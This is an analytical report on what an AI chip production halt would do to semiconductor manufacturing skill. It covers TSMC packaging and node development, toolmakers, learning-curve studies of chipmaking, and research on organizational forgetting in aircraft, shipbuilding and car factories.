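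The memory stack must be ready before CoWoS assembly begins. Epoch AI estimates that an accelerator's processor is made about 16 weeks before the accelerator ships and packaged about eight weeks before. If fabs stopped making accelerator processors, the packaging lines would run out of them roughly two months later.

### How much of this work would survive a halt?

TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, but Epoch AI, drawing on industry reports, puts it at 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, cites an estimate of 120,000–140,000 a month for 2026, with another 50,000–60,000 at outside packaging companies. DigiTimes reported that Nvidia had booked 800,000–850,000 wafers for the year, nearly two-thirds of the 1.3 million it forecasts for the whole industry (cited in Zuhair, *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s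 Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*). The HBM market has grown almost as fast, from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025 by Micron's estimate.

Buyers have remained short of capacity despite this expansion. In July, Wei said packaging was tight enough to limit his customers' growth, and in October he said demand still exceeded what TSMC could supply, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看！營收、獲利單季新高 德州擴廠有新進展* (2026). An AI chip halt would therefore most affect the work that has been limiting the supply of accelerators. If teams lost their skill at this work, accelerator production would recover slowly after the halt, even if the fabs were fully working.

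If the four large designers still take 90 percent, the remaining tenth of TSMC's 2026 capacity is 12,000–14,000 wafers a month. That is close to TSMC's entire capacity at the end of 2023, when it was packaging Nvidia's H100 in large numbers. But smaller AI companies account for some of that tenth, so the volume left after a halt would be lower.

Other products exercise parts of the same skill.

| Product | What it shares with accelerator packaging or HBM | What it lacks |
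|---|---|---|
| Newest iPhone processors | Placing chips on a shared wiring layer, moulding | HBM, very large packages |
| Some server processors | Silicon bridges, or memory bonded on top of a processor | Usually HBM |
| Network switches with built-in optics | Bonding chips directly on top of one another | Buyers outside AI data centers |
| Camera sensors in phones | Thinning and bonding wafers | Tall stacks with solder joints |
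| High-capacity server memory | Copper-filled holes, short stacks of DRAM | Stacks of 12 or 16 |
| Ordinary DRAM | The memory cells | Stacking |

Phones offer the most volume. DigiTimes reports that Apple's A20 processor is moving to a package called WMCM, which raises demand for chip-on-wafer capacity. WMCM puts the processor and its memory side by side on a common wiring layer. If each module covers about 3 square centimetres, a wafer carries around 200, and 100 million phones a year would need some 40,000 wafers a month, nearly three times TSMC's CoWoS capacity at the end of 2023. Operators would stay in practice at placing chips, moulding resin and finding bad joints, but not at the hard part, which is keeping a package flat when it is as large as a playing card.

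Network chips are a poorer substitute for AI orders than they seem, because many of the switches that use SoIC, TSMC's method of bonding chips together without solder, go into AI data centers. An AI chip halt would remove much of the reason to buy those switches. Borecraft's *TSMC’s “COUPE” is the keyword from the 2026 Technology Forum* (2026) cites a report that SoIC capacity will reach 30,000–40,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. AMD's processors with stacked cache memory would keep some SoIC lines running. Intel joins parts of its server processors with its own silicon bridges, so some bridge expertise would survive outside TSMC.

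DRAM makers would keep nearly all their skill at making memory cells and could sell the wafers as ordinary memory, but they have no comparable alternative market for the output of their stacking lines.

The history of CoWoS and HBM is somewhat reassuring, because engineers kept both processes running for years on a tiny fraction of today's orders. The chip designer Xilinx adopted CoWoS in 2012 for programmable chips that sold in small numbers, and AMD used HBM in a gaming graphics card in 2015. TSMC later expanded CoWoS roughly ninefold in about three years, which suggests that manufacturers can train a large workforce quickly if they have a small working line. Preserving such a line would be the priority in a halt. If manufacturers closed them all, they would have to rebuild from documents and whichever former staff they could find.

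### How a new node comes about

TSMC says that developing a technology such as A14, building the fabs and ramping them up now takes five to seven years. The work begins with experiments on transistor shapes and materials. Many of these experiments produce nothing usable. Engineers then settle on a combination and write design rules, such as how close two wires may run. From then on, the process is largely fixed, and the team tries to make it work on whole wafers.

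Engineers develop a new process mainly by making test chips. A typical test chip has blocks of SRAM, a fast memory made of millions of identical cells packed as tightly as the process allows. When a cell fails, engineers can tell from its address exactly where to cut the chip open and look. Other test chips imitate real products, because a process that makes good memory can still fail on long wires or irregular circuits. In July 2026, TSMC reported that A14's product-like test chip reached close to 90 percent of its target performance and that close to 90 percent of its 256-megabit SRAM blocks worked.

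Customers start working with TSMC long before the process is ready. They receive computer models of its transistors and wires and design test chips for TSMC to make. TSMC adjusts the process when a design exposes a problem. These designs are ahead of schedule for A14. TSMC will start risk production in 2027, a year before volume production. In risk production, customers buy wafers knowing that the process has not passed all its reliability tests.

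The first customers therefore supply evidence about the process as well as money. A phone chip would provide most of that evidence, since it contains SRAM, processor cores and dense wiring. But it can't show how the process performs with a processor eight times as large or with the heavy currents of an accelerator.

Making phone chips would also give engineers little practice at delivering power through the back of the wafer, as A16 does. To build this, engineers finish the transistors, bond the wafer face down to another, grind away nearly all the original silicon and put the power wires on the exposed side. TSMC plans to use the technique again in 2029 in A12, a variant of A14. Intel already makes laptop processors with power wires on the back, so the industry could keep the skill during a halt even if TSMC lost its early practice.

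New nodes also depend on new machines. Samsung and TSMC committed to ASML's High NA EUV scanners in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026). These scanners gather light over a wider angle and can print finer lines in one exposure. TSMC has said it can make A14 without them, so a delay would matter mainly for later nodes.

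A node's history is therefore longer than many pauses would be. If a pause began in late 2026, A14 would already be largely developed. Its successor would be at greater risk. Researchers are still choosing among options for that node, which would reach volume production around 2031.

### Spending on capacity and spending on technology

Market Business News reports that TSMC spent $40.64 billion on capital investment in the first nine months of 2026, almost as much as in all of 2025. Its budget for the full year is $60–64 billion, with 70–80 percent going to advanced processes and 10–20 percent to packaging, testing, the masks that carry chip patterns, and other items.

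Most of this money goes to expanding production of chips TSMC already knows how to make. The company is adding three 3-nanometer fabs and several 2-nanometer ones. Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns* reports that TSMC is trying to build and equip about 20 fabs at once, compared with the four or five that used to be normal. The same report gives forecasts for 2027 investment of $85 billion from Goldman Sachs and $90 billion from UBS. TSMC could scale back these plans. Asked when the additional Arizona fabs would open, Wei said the schedule depended on the market.

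Research and development costs far less. In January, TSMC put its R&D spending over the previous five years at $30 billion, an average of $6 billion a year, against capital spending of $167 billion. The R&D figure includes work on packaging and older technologies. Spending is higher now, but it must be below $14 billion a year, because all of TSMC's operating expenses, including sales and administration, came to $3.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about 8 percent of revenue.

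TSMC could cancel $30 billion of new fabs a year without dismissing one process researcher, so a collapse in capital spending would not by itself mean that development had stopped. The company would still lose some know-how, because engineers learn a great deal from installing and qualifying a new fab, and a company with several half-empty fabs would look for savings everywhere.

SEMI (2025), the trade association for chip manufacturing suppliers, expected AI to drive growth in capacity for 2-nanometer and newer nodes from less than 200,000 wafers a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 in 2028. It expected yearly spending on equipment for those nodes to rise from $19 billion in 2024 to $43 billion in 2028. The June 2025 forecast now looks low, given TSMC's expansion plans for 2027 and the roughly $8 billion it added to its 2026 budget in the middle of the year.

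### What toolmakers owe to AI

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, also said in October that customers were raising their forecasts, "driven primarily by their views on the size and duration of AI-related investments". ASML doesn't expect to meet all demand in 2027 or 2028, and some customers already want to order for 2030. Memory makers bought 46 percent of its equipment in the third quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026), and ASML expects its memory-related sales to grow by about 75 percent this year. HBM and the general memory shortage that AI has created both contribute to this growth.

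A halt would hit toolmakers harder than foundries, because a fab with too few orders can still make wafers but has no reason to buy more machines. Suppliers of deposition, etching and inspection equipment also depend on fabs' expansion plans, so they would face the same drop in orders.

ASML would continue to service and upgrade machines already in use. This work brought in €3.3 billion of its €11.7 billion in revenue in the third quarter, and it employs the engineers who know how scanners behave in a customer's fab. Upgrades would sell badly in a slump because their purpose is to get more wafers from each machine, but demand for repairs and spare parts would fall less.

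ASML could also afford to develop new machines when it was much smaller. It shipped the first High NA scanner at the end of 2023, a year in which its sales were about €28 billion, and had paid for most of the development in earlier years, when it sold less. This year it expects sales of €44–45 billion. Losing AI orders could return ASML to the size it was when it developed its newest machine, but its suppliers are now expanding to meet the boom, and some might not survive the drop in orders.

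### Could phones and PCs pay for the next node?

Phones, PCs, consoles and ordinary servers supported heavy investment before the AI boom. TSMC's capital spending in 2021 and 2022 totaled $66 billion (its five-year total minus the last three years), about half its revenue in those two years. ChatGPT appeared only in the last weeks of 2022. TSMC also finished developing its 3-nanometer node during this period. It was therefore possible for TSMC to invest $33 billion a year without an AI boom, although those years were unusual because chips were scarce, prices were high and customers expected rapid growth.

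The objection is that each node costs more than the last and improves less. TSMC says A14 capacity will cost even more to build than 2-nanometer capacity, but A14 fits only about 20 percent more circuitry into the same area. If an A14 wafer costs over 20 percent more than a 2-nanometer wafer, each transistor becomes more expensive. Phone makers would then be paying mainly for power savings, which TSMC puts at 25–30 percent at the same speed. As Kumar argues, customers outside AI may decide that the improvement isn't worth the price.

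Companies have reached that point before. GlobalFoundries stopped developing its next node in 2018, and Intel has been looking for outside customers to help pay for its own.

Nobody outside TSMC knows the full cost of a node, but the company's published figures allow a rough test. Suppose TSMC launches a node every three years and uses it to make and sell 200 million processors a year, all for high-end phones and laptops. At 500 working chips per wafer, it would need about 33,000 wafers a month. SEMI's forecast implies roughly $300 million of equipment for each thousand wafers of monthly capacity at 2 nanometers and below, so $400 million for the same capacity is a reasonable guess for A14. Buildings might add $4 billion. For R&D, the table uses TSMC's average spending from 2021 to 2025 as the low estimate and the $14 billion ceiling as the high one.

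| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Three years of R&D | $18 billion | $42 billion |
| Equipment and buildings | $17 billion | $17 billion |
| Total | $35 billion | $59 billion |
| Share of TSMC's revenue without AI data-center chips | 13% | 21% |
| Share of TSMC's revenue without any HPC | 19% | 33% |
| Cost per processor sold in three years | $58 | $98 |

TSMC could cover the cost. Even the high estimate is a third of the $15 billion a quarter that would remain without any HPC, and the company invested a larger share in 2021 and 2022. It also held $110 billion in cash and securities in mid-2026.

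The investment is less certain to pay off. Epoch AI assumes a typical price of $20,000 for a 3-nanometer wafer, or about $34 per phone processor. The price would have to double to recover $58 per processor within three years and cover perhaps $10 for materials, labour and power. The maker of a $1,000 phone could absorb the increase, but few makers of $300 phones would. Under the high estimate, the price would be more than three times today's, and even premium makers might stay on the old node for another year or two.

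The test is harsh in one respect, because fabs earn money for much longer than three years. TSMC's 7-nanometer node still brings in a tenth of the company's wafer revenue eight years after launch. If orders for chips for cheaper phones, PCs and cars kept the A14 lines just as busy for another three years, the low estimate would fall to $29 per processor and the high one to $49. TSMC could also equip much of a first A14 line with idle machines from fabs that had lost their AI orders.

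On these numbers, sales of phone and PC chips could probably pay for A14, though TSMC would charge higher prices and earn lower profits than it does now. They are less likely to cover later nodes, which will cost even more, because the phone market has stopped growing. Other sources of money might fill part of the gap. Japan's government, for example, is funding Rapidus, a new company that aims to make 2-nanometer chips, for national security reasons that have little to do with this year's demand.

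Launching nodes less often would save TSMC only a modest amount. If it launched one every five years instead of every three, it would spread the cost of equipment over more chips, but it would have to pay its researchers for two more years. The low estimate would fall only from $58 to $47 per processor. Larger savings would require a smaller research team, so a shortage of money could lead to a loss of skill. TSMC would have good reason to cut elsewhere first, because it spends much less on research than on its building programme, and a team takes far longer to replace than a construction contract. In a halt of a year or two, it could probably protect the team by postponing fabs. If the halt had no end date, managers would have to decide whether to keep paying thousands of specialists to develop the node after A14 without knowing who would buy it.

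## Statistical studies of how chipmakers learn from production

A foundry that lost its AI orders would still process many wafers for other customers. Whether that work would keep improving its skills depends on how much engineers learn from each additional wafer and how much experience with one product or node helps with another. Economists have used chip prices and sales to estimate both effects. They were not studying a pause, and their data end before AI accelerators became a large business.

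### The learning curve

Most of these studies use a formula called the learning curve:

c = c₁E^(−b)

Here c is the cost of making one more chip, E is accumulated experience (usually the number of chips or wafers made so far), c₁ is the cost of the first unit, and b measures how steeply cost falls as experience grows. Each doubling of experience multiplies cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls with each doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b). A learning rate of 20 percent means that 2^(−b) is 0.8, so b is about 0.32.

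Much of the fall in cost comes from yield. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, report that as much as 90 percent of a new chip's output can be faulty at first, and less than 10 percent later. If the cost of a wafer stays the same, that improvement cuts the cost of a working chip to a ninth. At a 20 percent learning rate, a cost reduction that large takes almost ten doublings of accumulated output, or nearly a thousandfold increase.

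A fab with steady output doubles its experience in its second year of production, but takes the next two years to double it again. A fall in orders therefore harms a young node most. The table uses the formula to show how much higher unit cost would be at the end of one bad year than at the end of a normal one, assuming steady output in earlier years and a 20 percent learning rate.

| Orders during the year | Node one year old | Node four years old |
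|---|---|---|
| One-third lower | 6% | 2% |
| Half | 10% | 3% |
| None | 25% | 7% |

Accelerators bring in roughly a fifth to a third of TSMC's wafer revenue from 5-nanometer and newer nodes, so an AI chip halt would probably resemble the first row more than the last. The loss could be larger on the newest node.

The industry's traditional figure for the learning rate was 28 percent. Irwin and Klenow traced it through two government reports to a Morgan Stanley newsletter from 1976. The underlying calculation compared average prices with total output between 1964 and 1975 and did not account for anything else that might have lowered prices.

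### Memory chips, 1974–1992

Irwin and Klenow had much better data. For every quarter from 1974 to 1992, they knew the average price of DRAM chips and how many each of 32 firms had shipped. The data cover seven generations, from 4-kilobit to 16-megabit chips, but leave out IBM and other companies that made memory only for their own use. Irwin and Klenow analysed two versions of the 16-kilobit chip separately, which gave them eight sets of estimates.

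The data did not include production costs, so they worked backwards from prices. In their model, a firm chooses its output knowing that extra chips will push down the market price. A firm with a large market share has more to lose from a lower price, so it holds back and earns a wider margin. This gives a simple relation:

c = p(1 − s/e)

Here p is the price, s is the firm's market share, and e is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Irwin and Klenow set e at 1.8, based on earlier research. A firm with the whole market would then have costs equal to 44 percent of its price, and a firm with a tenth of the market would have costs equal to 94 percent. If competitors cut a firm's share from the whole market to a tenth, the price would fall by more than half even if no firm had learned anything. Earlier studies mostly treated the price as if it were the cost,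 so their estimates of learning could have included such a drop.

A firm may sell cheaply at first because the experience it gains will reduce its later costs, so the c in the formula is today's cost minus the value of those future savings. The main estimates separate today's cost from that value.

The resulting learning rates range from 10 to 27 percent, depending on the generation, and average 20 percent. Changing e to 1.4 or 2.2 hardly affected the average. But the rates for individual generations can change a lot with the model. Adding a time trend to a simpler version of the model, to capture improvements that arrive whether or not a firm produces anything, lowered the learning rate for 1-megabit chips from 18 percent to 1 percent and raised the rate for 4-megabit chips from 19 to about 32 percent. Accumulated output and time increase together, so a few years of data are often not enough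 to separate their effects.

The effect of a pause depends on whether chipmakers' costs fall with time or with production. Improvements that come with time, such as better machines from suppliers, might partly continue while orders were low, but improvements that come from production would slow. Irwin and Klenow also had no data on research spending after a chip's launch, so some of what they measure as learning from output may be the result of that spending.

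Irwin and Klenow's data include one episode that somewhat resembles a pause. Under a 1986 trade agreement with the United States, Japan's government pressed its chipmakers to reduce output. Irwin and Klenow estimate that the effect on 64- and 256-kilobit chips was equivalent to a rise of about 25 percent in Japanese producers' costs. This doesn't establish that the producers lost skill, because the estimate relies on costs inferred from prices and market shares. A firm that has to produce less ends up with a smaller share of a market with higher prices, just like a firm whose costs have risen.

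They also measured how much firms learned from one another. A firm learned about three times as much from making one more chip itself as from a rival making one more, whether or not the rival was in the same country. But a firm's rivals together usually made more than three times as many chips as it did, so most of its experience still came from their production.

TSMC, by contrast, learns little from its rivals today. If a company makes 90 percent of advanced chips and learns a third as much from each chip a rival makes as from each of its own, rivals supply less than 4 percent of its experience. If TSMC fell out of practice, it would have few competitors to learn from.

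### Foundry wafers, 2004–2019

*Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, February 2026 draft) studies a business much closer to TSMC's. It uses 17,089 survey responses in which companies that design chips but own no fabs reported the price, quantity and technical details of the wafers they ordered from foundries between 2004 and 2019. The sample covers about a fifth of all such wafers and excludes memory. It identifies each foundry's country but not its name, so "Taiwan" in the data mostly means TSMC.

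Like Irwin and Klenow, they infer costs from prices, but they use a broader measure of experience:

E = 1 + own wafers on this node + α × own wafers on other nodes + μ × other countries' wafers on this node

"Own" means all the foundries in a country, which the model treats as one supplier. The estimated learning rate depends heavily on which of these terms the model includes.

| Experience included | Learning rate | 95% confidence interval |
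|---|---|---|
| Own wafers on this node | 4.5% | 3.6–5.4% |
| Also own wafers on other nodes | 12.4% | 6.3–18.1% |
| Also other countries' wafers on this node | 22.3% | 16.4–27.9% |

Goldberg and colleagues prefer the last version, in which b is 0.364, α is 0.179 and μ is 0.138. A wafer made on another node therefore adds a little under a fifth as much experience as one made on the same node, and a foreign wafer on the same node adds about a seventh as much. When they tried other assumptions about how foundries compete, the learning rate stayed between 22 and 23 percent.

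The 22 percent is not directly comparable with the 20 percent for memory, because a doubling means something different here. Suppose a supplier has made 10 million wafers on a node and 90 million on other nodes, and other countries have made 10 million on the same node. Its experience is worth about 27.5 million wafers under the formula. If it makes another 10 million on the node, its cost falls by 11 percent, half of the 22 percent for a full doubling of experience. The rate also rises as the definition of experience widens, partly because new output adds proportionally less to a larger stock, so the curve has to be steeper to account for the same fall in prices.

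Much of the evidence for learning across borders comes from latecomers. On the 90-nanometer node, Chinese foundries entered at much lower prices than those in Taiwan and Japan had charged, and their prices then fell slowly. Goldberg and colleagues interpret the low starting prices as a sign that Chinese foundries benefited from other countries' experience, which shared customers and equipment makers such as ASML may have passed on. They adjust for wages and each country's average subsidy, but can't rule out that China subsidised production most heavily at the start. However, foundries in other latecomer countries also entered at lower prices on another group of nodes.

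The survey records the price per wafer rather than per working chip, so it doesn't fully capture gains in yield. A contract may require the foundry to replace wafers whose yield falls below an agreed minimum, while the buyer bears the risk above that minimum. If yield then rises from 70 to 85 percent and the wafer price stays the same, the buyer's cost per working chip falls by 18 percent. The estimates may therefore leave out much of the learning about yield, which is the learning that matters most in a fab.

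Goldberg and colleagues also assume, without testing it, that all wafers on a node provide equal experience. They define a technology by wafer size and line width, so their model counts a wafer of phone chips the same as a wafer of large AI processors. If this were true, phone orders could replace accelerator orders one for one as a source of practice. The study also does not cover advanced packaging, the work that depends most on AI.

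Their results do suggest that foundries treat experience as an investment. In Taiwan, prices would typically have been 9 percent higher if suppliers had ignored how current output affects future costs. A foundry that values experience this way has a reason beyond immediate revenue to offer phone makers discounts during a halt, though the reason is weaker if it doubts it will need the experience.

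### Wafers or engineers?

In *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Hatch and Mowery (1998) find that yields improve because engineers deliberately work on improving them, not as an incidental by-product of volume. They argue that the learning curve misses this cause because it treats experience as something that accumulates whenever wafers pass through a fab. They also find that introducing a new process slows learning on existing ones, because scarce engineers are drawn away to fix the new one's problems.

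On this evidence, a halt that postponed the next node could speed up improvement on current ones if the foundry kept its engineers. A foundry that laid off many staff after a small fall in orders could lose more know-how than one that kept its staff through a larger fall. The formula would give the opposite result because it is based only on the number of wafers produced.

Engineers still need wafers for their experiments. *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Bohn, 1995) used detailed yield data from five plants to simulate controlled experiments. Random variation was high in all but the best plants, and it can hide the effect of a process change.

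Suppose the yields of wafers made in the same way have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. By a standard statistical calculation, engineers need about 100 wafers with the old settings and 100 with the new ones to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2-point improvement. If the standard deviation is twice as large, they need about 400 of each. Real experiments need more, because wafers that go through a machine together share some of the same disturbances.

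Even so, these are small numbers for a line that processes 30,000 wafers a month, and it could still run such experiments after losing a third of its orders. A line processing only a few hundred wafers a month would have real difficulty running them. Rare faults would become harder to find well before output fell that low.

Hatch and Mowery also found that a company effectively loses some knowledge when it moves a new process from development to manufacturing, because some of what engineers learn applies only to the place where they develop the process. Companies introduced new processes more successfully if they had dedicated development facilities, located development close to manufacturing and used the same equipment in both. Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (2001) argue in *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies* that success depends on reproducing complex routines within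 the firm.

These findings suggest a risk for a node that is ready when a halt begins. If TSMC finished developing A14 but postponed its launch for three years, it would have to keep enough of the development team to teach the production staff later.

### Does experience with one node help with the next?

The studies disagree on this question, and the answer matters more for a pause than whether the learning rate is 20 or 22 percent.

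Irwin and Klenow tested whether experience carries over from one generation of DRAM chips to the next by estimating how much making one chip of the previous generation adds to a firm's experience, as a fraction of making one new chip. Earlier experience helped materially in only two of seven cases. A 4-kilobit chip counted for about 0.36 of a 16-kilobit chip, and a 256-kilobit chip for about 0.13 of a 1-megabit chip. In four cases, including the two most recent generations, the fraction was practically zero. In the remaining case it was 0.31, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. They also note that seven firms with no DRAM experience successfully entered the market for 64-kilobit chips, while five firms left.

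In *Adoption of a Process Innovation with Learning-by-Doing*, Cabral and Leiblein (2001) studied which manufacturers adopt a new process technology. Manufacturers with production experience on the previous generation were more likely to adopt it, but they found no evidence that experience with older generations helped. Adoption is an indirect sign of skill, because a company that has recently built one generation probably also has the money and customers for the next.

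Goldberg and colleagues find that experience at one node carries over to others. However, their formula gives all other nodes the same weight, so a wafer made with twenty-year-old technology counts as much toward learning the newest node as a wafer from the node just before it. This fits poorly with Cabral and Leiblein's result. It also implies that TSMC, which has made many millions of older wafers, would begin each new node with most of its learning already done, which is hard to believe given how long real nodes take to ramp up. The estimate is better evidence that some experience carries over than of how much does.

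The type of chip may explain part of the disagreement. In the 1980s, a DRAM maker produced a few standard designs in huge numbers, and much of what its engineers learned may have applied only to those designs. A foundry makes many customers' designs on each node, so its engineers have more reason to look for lessons about the process itself, some of which they can take to the next node. So many firms made DRAM in the 1980s that a newcomer could probably also hire experienced people, whereas few people outside TSMC today have experience of mass production at the leading edge.

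The difference in method may matter more. Irwin and Klenow analyse each generation separately and allow every firm its own starting cost. If a firm began a new generation with good yields because of its earlier work, their model would record a low starting cost and count none of that advantage as carried-over experience. They could detect carry-over mainly from how costs changed while a firm made the old and new chips at the same time. Goldberg and colleagues allow each country only one cost level across all its nodes, so they can attribute a low starting cost on a particular node to experience.

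The first method therefore probably understates carry-over. The second may overstate it, because a supplier with more experience may also have larger research budgets and better machines. Together, the studies make partial carry-over from recent nodes more plausible than no carry-over at all or full carry-over from every node.

If little skill carries over from one node to the next, a pause would cause less lasting loss of skill. Engineers would have to learn a node launched in 2031 almost from the beginning with or without a pause, because expertise in the 3-nanometer node would be of little use for it. Years of making phone chips on existing nodes would also do little to prepare them.

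If much of the experience from one node carries over to the next, phone and PC orders would preserve a good part of what engineers need for the next node. But skipping a node would then be more expensive, because the following one would start with less experience. A rough calculation using the two fractions from the memory study assumes that a foundry normally makes 3 million wafers on a node before launching the next, and that the learning rate is 20 percent. The table shows how much higher the foundry's costs would be if it skipped a node, after the first million wafers on the new one.

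| Value of a wafer on the previous node | Previous node made at half the usual volume | Previous node skipped |
|---|---|---|
| None | No change | No change |
| 0.13 of a new wafer | 5% | 11% |
| 0.36 of a new wafer | 10% | 27% |

TSMC could absorb cost increases of this size, and they would shrink as it made more wafers. But the calculation assumes that the new process works well enough to sell chips. A company that fails to develop a process never produces chips with it, so the failure does not appear in price data. Cabral and Leiblein's finding is more relevant to the risk of failure. If experience with one generation makes a company more likely to adopt the next, skipping a generation could make the launch less likely as well as more expensive.

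### What these models leave out

Within a generation, both main models treat experience as the running total of past output, which never falls. If a fab made a million wafers and then stood idle for three years, the models would predict that it could resume at the same level of skill, even if half its engineers had left. The models can therefore show how much a fall in orders would slow learning, but they cannot show decay. Irwin and Klenow do disregard experience that is two generations old, but this is also an assumption rather than a finding.

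To detect decay, economists need a formula in which old output can count for less than recent output. They also need data from factories whose production has fallen sharply, because new experience can hide the loss of old experience while output is growing.

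## Statistical studies of forgetting in factories

Organizational forgetting is the loss of a company's production experience over time. It can happen without anybody forgetting anything, because experienced people retire or change jobs. A team may also do a task too rarely to stay good at it. Economists measure the loss by changing the learning model so that part of the old experience disappears each month before new output adds to it:

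Eₜ = dEₜ₋₁ + qₜ₋₁

Here E is experience, q is one month's output, and d is the retention rate, the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. If d is 1, the company loses no experience, and E is the total of its past output. If d is 0.96, the company loses 4 percent of its experience each month, and 61 percent is left after a year without production.

At steady output, experience stops growing once the monthly loss equals the monthly addition. With d at 0.96, this happens when the company's stock of experience equals 25 months of output. If output then falls by 30 percent and stays at that lower level, experience gradually falls by 30 percent too.

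Records of smooth production are of little use for estimating the forgetting rate, d. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard gives the example of data that could fit either a 20 percent learning rate with no forgetting or a 25 percent learning rate with 5 percent forgetting.

### An airliner that became harder to build

Lockheed built 250 L-1011 airliners between 1970 and 1984, in a market so unstable that yearly output ranged from 4 to 42. Benkard obtained Lockheed's records of the labour that went into each plane. By plane 112, in the fifth year, labour per plane had fallen to 226,000 hours, about a sixth of what the first plane took. It then rose to a second peak at plane 181, in March 1980.

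Lockheed was increasing production again by then. If the extra hours had come from idle workers kept on the payroll through the slump, hours per plane would have peaked earlier, when output was lowest. Benkard's explanation is that falling production brings layoffs, and a company often can't get the same workers back when orders recover. Lockheed's union contract added to the disruption. Senior workers could take junior workers' jobs during layoffs and had first claim on better jobs during expansions, so a single opening could move as many as ten people into unfamiliar work.

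The ordinary learning curve fits the first 112 planes well but leaves more than a third of the variation over the whole run unexplained. Adding forgetting to the model reduces the unexplained share to less than a tenth. Benkard estimates that Lockheed retained 95.2 percent of its experience each month, or 96.0 percent after allowing for a change of aircraft model in 1978. At those rates, Lockheed would have kept 55 to 61 percent of its experience after a year without production.

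The new model was the L-1011-500, which had a shorter fuselage and two fewer doors. Building an older plane gave workers only about 70 percent as much useful experience for the new type as building a new one did. The first L-1011-500 therefore needed about 25 percent more labour than another plane of the old type would have. If Lockheed had kept making both types in equal numbers, each plane would have taken about 11 percent more labour than if it had made only one type.

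Other economists doubt that Lockheed forgot so much. Clement (2011) reports in *Is forgetting a problem?* that Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski think earlier work overlooked simpler causes of rising costs. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had analysed the costs of the MD-80 airliner while working for its maker, McDonnell Douglas. The three built a model that included strikes, parts shortages and airlines' demands for spare parts, which could force a manufacturer to take parts from unfinished planes. The model tracked MD-80 costs closely without needing forgetting to explain them. When they applied it to the L-1011, forgetting had a much smaller role than in Benkard's estimates, though they had no Lockheed data on parts shortages and used a substitute measure.

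They also looked at costs before and after strikes at both companies. Costs rose slightly and soon returned to normal, which they take as evidence that the workers lost a little skill but the organization did not. This is a weak test, because Benkard's estimates imply that a three-month stop would raise labour per plane by only about 8 percent. Managers also stayed at work during the strikes and the workers came back, so a strike is a poor guide to what happens in a slump when a company permanently lays people off.

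The part about shortages is more persuasive, and it would also apply to a foundry. If orders returned quickly after an AI chip halt, chemical and equipment suppliers might need months to catch up. The foundry's costs would be high in the meantime even if its staff had lost no skill.

### How much did the shipyards forget?

The highest estimates of forgetting come from studies of Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships that American yards mass-produced during the Second World War. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, compared several organizations and concluded that production knowledge "depreciates rapidly". Benkard reports that this study and a later one of service franchises estimated that 75 to 85 percent of knowledge is retained from one month to the next. At those rates, no more than about 15 percent of a yard's experience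 would survive a year without production. Hiring and firing did not explain a significant part of the changes in the yards' productivity, so it is unclear how the yards could have lost knowledge so quickly.

Later archival work casts doubt on the high estimates. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, examined Calship, one of the largest yards. Output per worker rose partly because the yard acquired more equipment and partly because quality fell, as measured by the risk that a ship would develop dangerous fractures. A model that attributes the whole increase to experience will misestimate how much the workers learned, so its estimate of how much they forgot is unlikely to be reliable.

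Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, then re-estimated the rate with records from the US National Archives, which let him control for changes in what the yards were building. This correction matters because a yard that switches to a ship that is harder to build will need more hours even if it has forgotten nothing. He found much less forgetting than earlier studies had, and concluded that the rate "may well be zero". The physicist César Hidalgo, quoted in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, puts Thompson's estimate at 3 to 6 percent a month. At those rates, a yard that stopped production would keep between 48 and 69 percent of its experience after a year.

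Benkard's estimate of 4 percent a month falls within that range, which is some reason to think the rate is plausible for heavy manual assembly. But critics have found other explanations for part of the loss in both industries, so the true rates may be lower.

### Is the knowledge in the workers or in the plant?

A foundry that dismisses a third of its line workers loses a good deal of its production knowledge if that knowledge is mostly in their heads, but much less if it is in machine settings, routines and the engineers who maintain them.

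In *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, Levitt, List and Syverson (2012) followed nearly 200,000 cars through one assembly plant during a production year, using records of defects at several hundred points on the line. The plant had just redesigned its cars and its production process, so everyone had much to learn. Average defects fell from about 70 per car to about 20 in eight weeks, and to about 10 by the end of the year.

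Seven weeks after the start, the plant added a second shift of new workers, who had trained by watching the first shift for a week. The second shift had slightly fewer defects than the first from the beginning, and on average its defect rate stayed about 5 to 10 percent lower. If the knowledge had belonged to the first group of workers, the newcomers should have made many more mistakes. Absences also had little effect. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of absent workers raised defects by only a seventh of a standard deviation.

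Introducing new car variants caused far more defects than bringing in new workers. Two later variants each had many defects at first, even though experienced workers were building them. When production of the last variant started, defects on the closely related original model also rose by almost 30 percent for a few weeks. Levitt and colleagues conclude that much of the plant's knowledge was in its equipment and organization.

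This is encouraging for a foundry that has to replace some of its operators. But the second shift joined a plant where the first shift was still working and engineers had already fixed many of the early problems. Staff at a reopened fab might have no experienced colleagues to learn from.

Levitt and colleagues also estimated that the plant lost 3 to 7 percent of its experience every week, which over a month would be about as fast as the early shipyard estimates. But adding forgetting to the model barely improved its fit. The plant was also raising output for much of the period and had no long slump that could have revealed a loss. Defects were higher on Mondays than on other workdays, which is consistent with skills fading over the weekend, but Levitt and colleagues suspect that Mondays have other problems too.

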